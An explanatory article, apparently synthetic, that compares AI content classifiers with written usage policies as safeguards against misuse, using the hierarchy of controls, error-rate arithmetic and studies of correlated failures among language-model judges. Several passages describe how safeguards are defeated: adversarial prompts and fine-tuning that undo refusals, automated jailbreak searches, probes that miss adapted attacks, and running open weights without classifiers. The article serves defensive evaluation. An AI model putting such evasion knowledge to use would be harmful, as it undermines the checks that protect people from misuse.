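# Automated content classifiers and written usage policies as safeguards against AI misuse

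## Usage policies, content classifiers and the ranking of safeguards

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or to do what its provider forbids. Providers try to prevent it mainly with usage policies and content classifiers. Usage policies, also called acceptable-use policies, are written rules on what users may not do with a model. Content classifiers are trained models that score a request, an answer or a whole exchange for forbidden content and trigger an action, such as a block, when the score passes a set level.

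Safety engineers have long ranked protections built into a machine or process above rules that people must choose to follow. This ranking would usually place a classifier above a policy. But it was developed for safeguards such as machine guards and ventilation, whereas a classifier is a statistical model that makes mistakes at measurable rates. Whether a classifier should rank above a policy depends on how often each fails, and whether it fails by allowing misuse or by blocking legitimate use.

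Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, gathered the usage policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current chatbots and image generators. Developers make these policies legally binding by including them in their terms of service or in the licence under which they release a model. The policies allow developers to punish a breach, e.g. by limiting the number of queries a user may send or by closing the account. A model card, which describes a model, may also list unsuitable uses, but nobody can enforce it as a contract. Klyman distinguishes usage policies, which govern the user, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model may produce and which developers implement through training or a classifier.

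### The path of a forbidden request

Suppose a user asks an online chatbot for a program that will break into a company's network and encrypt its files for ransom. Providers differ in the layers of safeguards they use, but a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes most of those that might apply to the request.

A written rule applies before the user types anything. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits creating or distributing malware and ransomware, and gaining unauthorised access to networks. The rule cannot stop anyone from typing a prohibited request, but it works if the user knows of it and complies, or if the company later discovers the breach and acts. This makes it a procedural control, a safeguard that works through rules, instructions, review or sanctions and so depends on people. Occupational safety specialists call this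 an administrative control.

If the user sends the request anyway, the model may refuse it. Developers train the model to refuse after it has acquired its general abilities, by fine-tuning it on examples of refused requests and rewarding answers that human raters or other AI systems prefer. Trained refusal is an engineered control, a safeguard built into the system that acts whether or not the user cooperates. It changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum, adversarial prompts can get past it, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Developers who try to correct for this can make the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

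One content classifier scores the request to a model, often together with the earlier conversation, and another scores the model's answer. In some systems, the second classifier runs while the model is still producing the answer, so the service can cut it off partway. The simplest way to build a classifier is to give a general language model a short instruction to judge whether a text is harmful. This takes little effort to set up but adds cost and delay to every exchange. Fine-tuning a model for the purpose takes longer but usually gives a classifier that is faster and cheaper to run. A linear probe is even cheaper. This very simple classifier works on the main model's activations (the intermediate numerical states of its computation) instead of on the text, and it generally needs retraining for each new version of the model.

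When a score exceeds a set threshold, the service may block or alter the answer, end the session, or hold the exchange for human review. It may also send the request to a less capable model, which is known as fallback. These measures work without the user's cooperation, so input and output classifiers count as engineered controls.

Anthropic tells users that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and the ransomware request illustrates why. The company's policy permits security testing authorised by a system's owner, and a tester hired by the owner could send much the same words as an extortionist. A classifier given only the text cannot take account of the tester's contract with the owner. Anthropic lets such users apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program, which adds a procedural step (an application, with eligibility criteria) to an engineered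 control. Providers may also deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones pass.

Even if every automatic layer fails and the user receives a working program, a provider that keeps logs can still find the exchange afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum reports that on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees assess flagged content when the automated classification falls short of a confidence threshold or the context is complex. People may be better than software at judging ambiguous cases, at least for now, but they are slow, their number does not grow with traffic, and users may object to strangers reading their conversations. Later review combines automated and human control, since reviewers interpret content that software has selected.

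The last step is the sanction. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. An account ban again combines a written rule with an engineered control, since someone applies the rule in deciding on the ban and software then locks the account. The policy also helps keep the same person from opening another account by prohibiting this form of ban evasion, just as it prohibits attempts to bypass the guardrails. The written policy therefore covers evasion of the engineered controls as well as the conduct they are meant to catch.

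A provider can use all of these layers only when it runs the model on computers it controls. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's sample openly released the weights of their flagship model, the numerical parameters that let anyone run it elsewhere. People who download such a model can add classifiers, but the original developer cannot ensure that the classifiers stay on. The download includes only the model's trained refusals and the licence terms.

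### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank safeguards using the hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), sets out five levels in order of preference. For example, a print shop whose solvent-based inks give off harmful fumes could use controls at every level. Most levels have a rough counterpart among the measures against AI misuse.

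| Level | In the print shop | Nearest counterpart for AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Change the process so that it needs no solvent | Keep dangerous material out of the training data |
| Substitution | Switch to plant-based inks | Offer a less capable or more specialised model |
| Engineering controls | Install ventilation that draws the fumes away | Content classifiers; limits on what the model can connect to |
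| Administrative controls | Rotate workers so that each spends fewer hours at the press | Usage policies, human review, account sanctions |
| Personal protective equipment | Issue respirators and gloves | Defences held by possible victims, e.g. tools that find weaknesses in their own software |

NIOSH prefers the upper three levels because they control exposure "without significant human interaction", whereas administrative controls and protective equipment require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. In *Hazard Prevention and Control*, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes the third level, engineering controls, as isolating people from the hazard, and the fourth, administrative controls, as changing the way people work.

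The safeguards at the top of the table are hard to apply to AI. Much of the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps a doctor or a network administrator, so removing it from the training data would make the model less useful to legitimate users. A model may also piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material, and a user can supply the missing knowledge within the conversation. For these reasons, the Frontier Model Forum regards data filtering as a measure to combine with others. In practice, developers must therefore choose largely among safeguards at the third and fourth levels, which include classifiers and usage policies.

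Some versions of the hierarchy have a further level. *The Administrative Hierarchy of Controls*, an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, cites the American standard ANSI Z10, which places warnings between engineering and administrative controls. A siren or warning light is a physical feature of the workplace, but it doesn't protect people who ignore it. Similarly, an on-screen notice that a request appears to break the rules is built into the system but only works if the user heeds it. The article adds that a well-designed administrative control will often be better than a poorly designed engineering control. If so, a safety manager can use the hierarchy to decide which kind of control to consider first, but not to determine which of two particular safeguards is better.

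Product-safety standards follow a similar order with fewer steps. ISO 12100, the international machinery safety standard, requires designers to apply protective measures in a fixed order called the three-step method. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), which is identical to the 2010 international text, sets out the steps. The designer begins with inherently safe design, e.g. by making a gap between moving parts too narrow for any part of the body to enter. If design cannot remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough, the designer adds guards and other protective devices. The last step is to provide information for use, which includes operating procedures, warnings about the remaining risks, training requirements and a description of any protective equipment. The standard expressly forbids using this information as a substitute for the earlier steps.

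Guards rank only in the middle of this scheme because experience has shown that they can fail and that people get around them. A classifier is much more like a guard than like inherently safe design, because it stands between the user and a capability that the model still has. A usage policy corresponds to information for use, except that an AI provider, unlike a saw manufacturer, can close a customer's account.

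Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act sets out a comparable sequence. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, which incorporates amendments up to July 2026, providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. For risks they cannot eliminate, they must adopt mitigation and control measures where appropriate. They must also give information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Unlike ISO 12100, the article does not expressly ban replacing design with instructions, but its reference to risks that cannot be eliminated implies much the same order. The article covers only high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes, for instance, certain systems for recruitment and credit scoring. A general chatbot is not in that category merely because it is a chatbot. Providers of high-risk systems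 must evaluate the risks that arise under reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

AI-specific classifications separate content classifiers from usage policies, as the workplace analogy does. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* draws 831 mitigations from 13 earlier frameworks and sorts them into four categories. It lists input and output filters under technical and security controls, and acceptable use policies under operational process controls, alongside identity checks on customers. That second category also includes automated misuse detection after release, so the same classifier can fall into either category depending on whether it blocks an answer immediately or flags cases for later review. The Frontier Model Forum likewise separates technical mitigations, which modify the model, its training or its deployment infrastructure, from administrative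 ones, which establish policies and decision-making processes. Its report describes developers as combining their measures in complementary layers, whereas the claim that one kind outranks the other comes from safety engineering.

### How a classifier errs

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system acts, whereas a fixed guard on a saw either covers the blade or leaves it exposed. Each exchange then has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the system acts on it. Suppose that a service handles 1,000 exchanges, that 20 of them are harmful, and that the classifier sorts them as follows.

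| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Legitimate exchanges | 49 (false positives) | 931 (true negatives) | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful before any safeguard acts (here 20 of 1,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches (16 of 20, or 80%). The false negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges it misses (4 of 20, or 20%). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate exchanges it wrongly flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful (16 of 65, or about 25%).

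The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 49 wrongful flags, but the first is calculated over legitimate exchanges and the second over flags. In this example, a legitimate user has only a 5% chance of a wrongful flag on any one exchange, yet three quarters of all flags are wrongful. Overall accuracy is less informative than either. The classifier sorts 94.7% of the 1,000 exchanges correctly, while one that never flagged anything would score 98%.

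Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate use. At a lower setting, the classifier might catch 19 of the 20 harmful exchanges and wrongly flag 98 of the legitimate ones. Recall would rise to 95%, the false positive rate would double to 10%, and precision would fall to about 16%. Which setting is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a wrongful block, so a provider may reasonably choose differently for biological weapons than for rude jokes.

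These rates describe a classifier's performance on a given collection of exchanges, but a determined attacker will search for the exchanges on which it does worst. Providers therefore also use red teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard to measure how well it works. They most want to rule out a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that defeats a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain.

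A written policy has no threshold, but it can still fail to prevent misuse when users ignore it, and it may lead others to give up permitted work because a clause is broad or vague. Klyman observes that scrupulous enforcement can obstruct researchers and limit beneficial uses. The four cells of the table are much harder to fill in for a policy than for a classifier, because users whom a policy deters leave no record of it.

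### Classifiers that take a policy as input

Building a classifier requires first deciding what content is forbidden, and developers usually set this out in a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which staff curate thousands of examples and label them safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The training data doesn't include the policy itself, so the classifier learns only patterns in how people applied it and has to be retrained if the policy changes. In another method, developers write a classifier constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden content, and use it to generate the training examples.

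OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of language models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that anyone may download. Each model takes a written policy and the content to judge under it, then produces a chain of reasoning and a conclusion. The developer decides what to do with that conclusion. A gaming forum, for instance, could supply a rule on posts about cheating and change the wording the next day without retraining the model. According to OpenAI's announcement, the design comes from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks.

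This flexibility requires more computing power and time. In some launches OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of its total compute to safety reasoning. To save compute and time in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall to find relevant content, and passes only that content to Safety Reasoner. Sometimes the tool runs alongside the conversation so that users do not have to wait for it, but the service may then intervene only after some unsafe content has appeared.

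A model given a written policy may also apply it incorrectly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models received several policies at once and had to classify each text under all of them. The larger model got every label right for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the larger base model without the additional training. Because a single wrong label makes the whole text count as wrong, accuracy on any one policy must be at least as high as these figures and is probably much higher.

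Results were closer together on two public datasets with simpler labels, which were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data. On ToxicChat, a set of user queries to an open-source chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly below the 81.0% of gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model. OpenAI also found that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning may misstate the policy it is supposed to interpret.

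A classifier of this type takes the written policy as input, so drafting, which used to be a matter for lawyers and policy staff, now directly affects error rates. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* announces a set of written policies for protecting teenagers, formatted so that developers can feed them directly to gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises on how long such a policy should be.

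Usage policies also depend on classifiers, since a provider with millions of users cannot enforce its policy by reading every conversation, and classifiers commonly find the cases that lead to a warning or a ban. A gap in one safeguard can therefore cause a gap in the other. If a policy omits some form of misuse, a classifier built on that policy is likely to let it through, and the reviewers who rely on the classifier's flags will probably never see it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

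## Why built-in controls outrank rules, and whether the reasons apply to a learned filter

Safety engineers prefer built-in controls mainly because people make mistakes. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) traces most versions of the hierarchy of controls to three ideas. The first is that accidents result from exposure to hazards, so removing the hazard should work best. The second is that humans are fallible, so a control that depends less on human behaviour should fail less often. The third is that stronger controls tend to be harder to design and install. A machine guard ranks above a warning sign because of the second idea, since a press that cannot close while its guard is open protects a tired worker as well as an alert one.

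### How well the evidence supports the ranking

In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 workplace interventions, from a literature search that ended in July 2015. They found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, particularly when the controls didn't depend on a worker's "decision-to-use". General coaching and safety training did less, although they caution that training is ineffective on its own rather than useless. They rated only about a third of the studies as high quality.

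Laws and their enforcement had smaller effects but reached far more people. Two evaluations of national measures accounted for 31.7 million of the roughly 32 million people the studies counted. A usage policy similarly binds every customer who accepts the terms, so even a small effect on each user could prevent a lot of misuse. However, the authors judged the evidence on administrative controls insufficient or limited, so it is unclear whether these controls work poorly or researchers have seldom tested them well.

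In a 2026 systematic review, *What is a safety 'control'?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell concluded that the hierarchy rests more on professional consensus than on empirical evidence. They also found no agreed definition of a control and no validated scheme for judging whether one is adequate. Their findings conflict less than they seem to with the review by Dyreborg and colleagues, which compared broad classes of intervention. Its results support placing engineering above attempts to change workers' behaviour, but they do not validate the exact order of all five levels.

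Safety professionals still use the ranking. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* describes a training programme for patient safety specialists in England's National Health Service (NHS). The programme, which 483 people completed, taught the hierarchy as a preferred order of action. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, researchers graded the recommendations in hospital investigation reports as strong, medium or weak by type. Altering an electronic form so that only a doctor of a certain rank could authorise a change counted as strong, while staff training counted as weak. The researchers used the grade as a proxy for likely effectiveness, so they did not need to measure it. The same method would rank a content classifier highly just because it is software.

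### Five reasons, four safeguards

Built-in controls are preferred because of five properties that a machine guard usually has. A keyword list (a fixed set of forbidden words or text patterns), a learned classifier and a written policy each have some of these properties.

| Property | Machine guard | Keyword list | Learned classifier | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without the user's cooperation | Yes, unless someone removes it | Yes, where the provider runs it | Yes, where the provider runs it | No, apart from sanctions after a breach |
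| Has known failure modes | Largely | Yes, since staff can read every rule | Only in part | Broadly, but not who will break it |
| Has a strength that tests can measure before use | Yes | Yes, for familiar subjects | Yes, for familiar subjects and attackers | Hardly |
| Keeps working under repeated demand | Yes, with maintenance | Not once someone finds a gap | Not reliably against someone searching for gaps | Partly, since a ban can end the attempts |
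| Fails independently of what it guards | Usually | Probably, to a large extent | Doubtful if both are language models | Largely, unless enforcement relies on the same classifier |

A classifier works without the user's cooperation only while the provider runs the model, because people who download the weights can run the model without the classifier. Even when the provider runs the model, a classifier that only flags cases for human review depends on the reviewers' response. For this reason, Schwab's blog post applying the hierarchy to software treats automated monitoring as partly administrative.

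A safeguard's measured miss rate can depend heavily on whether referrals to a human reviewer count as catches. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied safeguards that decide whether an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use other software, may carry out an action it proposes. One was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, much like a keyword list, and the other four were language models acting as judges. One judge referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does.

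Engineers can usually list the ways in which a physical guard fails, e.g. a hinge wears out or someone props it open. A keyword list is even easier to inspect, although an attacker who knows the keywords can avoid them. A learned classifier is harder to inspect because its developers cannot find its mistakes by examining its parameters, and they discover most of them by testing. When safety engineers need very high confidence in a critical component, they do not consider testing enough and also want to understand thoroughly how the component works. Some therefore trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler parts that they can analyse.

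*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a test of seven safeguards placed around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One of them, a linear probe, seemed accurate on ordinary text. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it scored the harmful one higher about 93% of the time. It also blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain wording, but it blocked none of the prompts that an automated attacker had adapted. Nobody could have seen this weakness from the results on ordinary text. A written policy can fail too, but in ways that are at least familiar, since people may not read it, may misunderstand it or may choose to ignore it.

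Providers can test a classifier before release, whereas they can hardly test a policy's effect on users who have not yet arrived. This is probably the classifier's clearest advantage, but only if someone has actually done the testing. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sets out four levels of evidence for a control:

- **Present:** the control exists and someone has recorded it.
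- **Designed:** reviewers have checked, among other things, that the model has no way around the control and that it fails safe.
- **Observed:** its measured effectiveness meets thresholds that the evaluators set in advance, even at the pessimistic end of the statistical uncertainty.
- **Verified:** an independent party has confirmed the evidence.

Under the scheme, a control that misses its threshold stays at "designed", however thorough the test, and a control that only its own team has measured cannot rise above "observed". The scheme covers human approval as well as technical controls, so a well-tested procedure can have better evidence than an untested filter.

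Even a good measurement may not hold for other data. Yang's text-pattern rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of two collections but 52.9% (46 of 87) in a third, which covered subjects the rules did not target, such as cloud services. The low figures also make the rules look better than they are, because the developers had tuned them on one of the first two collections and patched them after using the other to find gaps.

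A learned classifier's result depends on the attacker too. The strongest safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's set was a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts and answers. It cut one automated attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second kind, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time. The measured result also depends on the grader. Replacing the automated labels with a human annotator's, in the cases the annotator had reviewed, raised the first attacker's measured success rate by up to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard.

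A machine guard stops the hundredth hand much as it stopped the first because workers are not looking for a gap in it, whereas an attacker is looking for a gap in a filter. With no added safeguard, Vicuna-7B complied with 7% of the harmful requests in plain wording and 74% after the automated search. The model is old and its refusals were weak, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show how much persistence can reduce an engineered control's effectiveness. A provider can enforce a written policy by closing the account of someone who keeps trying, which prevents further attempts at least until that person opens another account.

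### When one language model guards another

Independence is the hardest of the five properties to establish for a learned classifier. McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli, of the University of York, warn of common-cause failure when one language model guards another. The two models may have similar architectures and overlapping training data, or even share a base model, so a text that causes one to fail may cause the other to fail too.

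The warning forms part of their white paper *AI Guardrails*, which proposes a tentative hierarchy of controls for AI. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) presents it as a way to use safety engineering to make the loose idea of a guardrail more specific. The hierarchy has five levels:

1. **Conventionally assured controls.** Assurance, as the University of York uses the term, means justified confidence. A fixed limit on which databases a model may open would probably qualify, because engineers can analyse it without understanding the model.
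2. **Assurable learned controls.** These are trained components for which developers can gather convincing evidence. A small classifier with one narrow task is a likelier candidate than a general chatbot.
3. **Human control.** The university also requires assurance that human controls are effective and reliable. A supervisor who receives an alert too late to act would not meet that requirement.
4. **Changes inside the model.** Trained refusals are the obvious example.
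5. **Hybrids.** These combine different kinds of control.

Unlike the workplace hierarchy, this order places human control above trained refusals, even though refusals work without anyone's intervention. A control's rank seems to depend on how far engineers can justify trusting it, rather than on whether it is technical or procedural. A content classifier therefore reaches the second level only if its developer can justify trusting it, which is hard when the classifier is a general language model with a short instruction to judge other models' output. A usage policy has no obvious level, since it instructs users rather than helping anyone supervise the model.

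Measurements from 2025 and 2026 support the concern about shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. A provider that buys a better guard from another supplier may therefore get less independence than it expects.

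Studies of particular tasks also find that models tend to make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. None of this work tested whether models fail to detect the same cases of misuse.

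Yang tested something close to that. The layer of text patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 1.4% of the actions, close to the 1.3% that both missed in the test. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%.

To compare such pairs, Yang calculated the number of independent layers that would give the same result:

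n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the share of dangerous actions that all the layers miss, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two independent layers give n = 2, and two layers with equal miss rates that always fail together give n = 1. When referrals to a human counted as misses, pairs of judges gave n between 1.2 and 1.4, and the text patterns combined with one judge gave n between 1.9 and 2.1. Adding a judge from another company made little difference. Adding a crude list of patterns to one judge therefore helped about as much as adding an independent layer, and adding a second judge helped much less.

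Yang does not claim to have shown that the patterns and the judges are independent, because the sample was too small to pass the planned independence tests. The correlation was low, but the patterns still had a 52.9% miss rate on unfamiliar subjects.

Models may also fail together because some cases are hard for every safeguard. Yang attributed 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failures to this, depending on the method of calculation. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the difficulty of the request accounted for 71% of the association between their safeguards, excluding the guard model. No pair of safeguards failed together detectably more often than two separate runs of the same attack did on the model with no safeguard. These figures make the York warning about a shared weakness plausible but don't prove it. A provider that multiplies miss rates will underestimate its risk under either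 explanation. The explanation matters more when the provider chooses a remedy, because a different type of safeguard can compensate for a shared weakness but may also struggle with cases that are hard for every safeguard.

Shared errors can distort the tests. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. A provider that uses a language model to label its classifier's test set may overestimate the classifier's accuracy for the same reason. Extra layers also increase wrongful blocks. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but the assembled system refused 83%.

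### Failure probabilities and adversaries

Chemical plants also combine imperfect safeguards, and their engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate the remaining risk. They estimate how often a dangerous event would begin and how likely each safeguard is to fail when needed, then multiply these figures. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) describes the automatic layers as a mature form of AI that imitates human control. These layers include the process control system, alarms, emergency shutdown and safety instrumented systems, which act when a measurement passes a safe limit. An operator who responds to an alarm can be another layer.

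In an invented example, a reactor overheats once in ten years, the operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100. An explosion should then occur about once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year). The operator reduces the risk by a factor of 10, while the shutdown, which is the built-in control, reduces it by a factor of 100.

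The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the shutdown use the same temperature sensor, and faults in this sensor cause all of the shutdown's failures. The operator would then receive no alarm whenever the shutdown failed. The explosion would occur about once in 1,000 years, as often as it would without the alarm.

A provider might want to enter a classifier's miss rate into such a calculation. For careless or casual misuse, the miss rate on ordinary traffic may serve as a rough failure probability if the traffic stays much the same. A red-team success rate cannot be used this way for a determined attacker because the attacker, unlike an overheating reactor, searches for the conditions under which the safeguard fails, and can then reuse whatever worked or pass it on.

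A red-team rate therefore depends on the attackers and their budget as well as the classifier, which is why the same guard model could let through 3% of attempts in one trial and 19% in another. Another filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's set blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another, so even a ranking of safeguards may change with the attacker. Testing layers separately does not remove this dependence, since an attacker who faces the whole system will look for inputs that pass every layer. Yang, whose test actions did not come from an adaptive attacker, gives the same warning about relying on two layers that look nearly independent.

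### What each safeguard can observe

The text of an exchange often omits the fact that makes a use harmful. A shopkeeper might ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice to send to a late customer, and a fraudster might ask for the same reminder to send to a thousand people who owe nothing. The two requests can be identical, and then no improvement in a text classifier would separate them. Authorisation raises the same difficulty, as with the hired security tester, and every safeguard in Yang's study received only the text of the proposed action.

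| Safeguard | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | The exact words of a request or answer | The same idea in other words; the meaning of a word in context |
| Content classifier | The request, the answer and often the earlier conversation | The user's real purpose and authority; what the user does with the answer |
| Human reviewer | Flagged exchanges and, where the provider keeps them, account records | Exchanges that nobody flags; most conduct outside the service |
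| Written policy | Nothing by itself, but staff can apply it to evidence from any source | Breaches that nobody discovers or reports |

A written policy can prohibit fraud itself, whatever words the fraudster used to prepare it. It can make permission depend on a contract or a professional qualification, and cover conduct after the conversation, such as passing off a generated image as a real photograph. Staff can enforce it using evidence that no filter would receive, such as a victim's complaint or a police inquiry. But that evidence has to reach the provider first, and by then the harm has often happened.

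Liberati and colleagues give a more general reason to consider what a control covers as well as its rank. They classified 42 safety measures that clinical teams had planned in four NHS hospitals, and found 35 administrative controls, six engineering controls and one substitution. They questioned the ranking rather than the hospitals' choices. They argued that it sorts controls by superficial type, so that a lecture and a realistic team exercise both count as weak because both are training. They also argued that it neglects the organisational support that any control needs to work.

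Their objection about fit is the most relevant to AI misuse. If a hazard arises because staff do not know a procedure, training may help more than new equipment. The study did not measure whether the 35 administrative controls reduced harm, so it gives an argument against the ranking but no evidence that the hospitals' choices worked. Hospital staff generally want their patients to be safe, which makes them similar to AI users who would break a rule only by mistake. A clear policy may be enough for those users.

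Clearer wording in a usage policy will not deter an extortionist. When the text itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a nerve agent, a classifier is a better safeguard than a rule because it can stop the answer from reaching someone who ignores the rule. A fraudulent invoice reminder may contain nothing for a classifier to detect, so the provider must rely on its policy and on someone reporting the fraud.

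## What error rates imply: rare misuse, repeated attempts and limits on filtering

Even when the text of an exchange reveals misuse, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong because misuse is rare. A hypothetical service might handle 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system with classifiers refused over 95% of test jailbreaks and increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later system. The example treats the 95% as recall and the other two figures as false positive rates, which assumes that nearly all of the refused traffic was legitimate.

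### Why a block can tolerate errors that a ban cannot

| Each day | At a 0.38% false positive rate | At a 0.05% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 5 |
| Legitimate exchanges wrongly flagged | about 38,000 | about 5,000 |
| Wrongful flags for each harmful exchange caught | 400 | 53 |
| Precision | about 0.25% | about 1.9% |

With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, the formula is:

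precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Legitimate exchanges outnumber harmful ones so heavily that precision depends far more on the false positive rate, f, than on recall, r. Perfect recall would raise precision in the right-hand column only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

Computer security specialists met this problem earlier, with software that searches a network's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson assumed 2 intrusions among 100,000 events a day. Even if the software detected every intrusion, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean that only about 2% of alarms were genuine. Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring alarms well before the share of genuine ones fell that low. He based this on studies of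 industrial control rooms, because nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

Precision also depends on how common the misuse is. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful instead of 100, the same classifier at the 0.05% rate would have a precision of about 66%. A flag for a common kind of misuse, such as spam, can therefore be much better evidence than a flag for weapons research, even if the two classifiers are equally accurate. Providers rarely know the true base rate, so they cannot calculate precision from test results alone.

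Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. At the lower false positive rate, the service takes 53 wrongful actions for every harmful exchange it catches. A wrongly blocked user loses an answer and perhaps a few minutes rewording the request. Blocking 53 legitimate requests seems reasonable if it stops one request for help with a nerve agent. Closing 53 accounts or reporting 53 innocent people to the police is much harder to justify. A service that closed an account at every flag would close up to 5,000 legitimate accounts a day. Someone who sends 20 legitimate requests a day would average three or four wrongful flags a year, so most regular users would eventually lose their accounts.

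Human review can raise precision before anyone loses an account. At three minutes each, reviewing the 5,095 daily flags would take about 255 hours, a full working day for 32 reviewers. If the reviewers upheld 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the wrongful ones, they would uphold about 90 flags on harmful exchanges and 50 on legitimate ones. More than a third of the upheld flags would still be mistakes, which is too many for automatic referral to the police.

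Repeated flags also increase confidence that a user is a misuser. If 100 million new users each sent two requests, and 1,000 of them were misusers whose requests were all harmful, about 900 misusers would receive two flags. Only 25 legitimate users would if errors were independent, so 97% of the users with two flags would be misusers.

But wrongful flags probably cluster on particular people. Suppose that 1 legitimate user in 1,000 is a toxicologist or security tester whose work triggers a flag 20% of the time, and that everyone else is wrongly flagged 0.03% of the time. The average is still 0.05%, but about 4,000 legitimate specialists would receive two flags, and the share of misusers among users flagged twice would fall to 18%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond to such signals, since acting on every one is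 costly and ignoring them all makes the system useless. Because legitimate specialists can keep triggering flags, a provider should also look at who the user is before closing an account, however many flags it has waited for.

### Repeated attempts and account bans

A misuser whose request fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

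1 − (1 − p)^k

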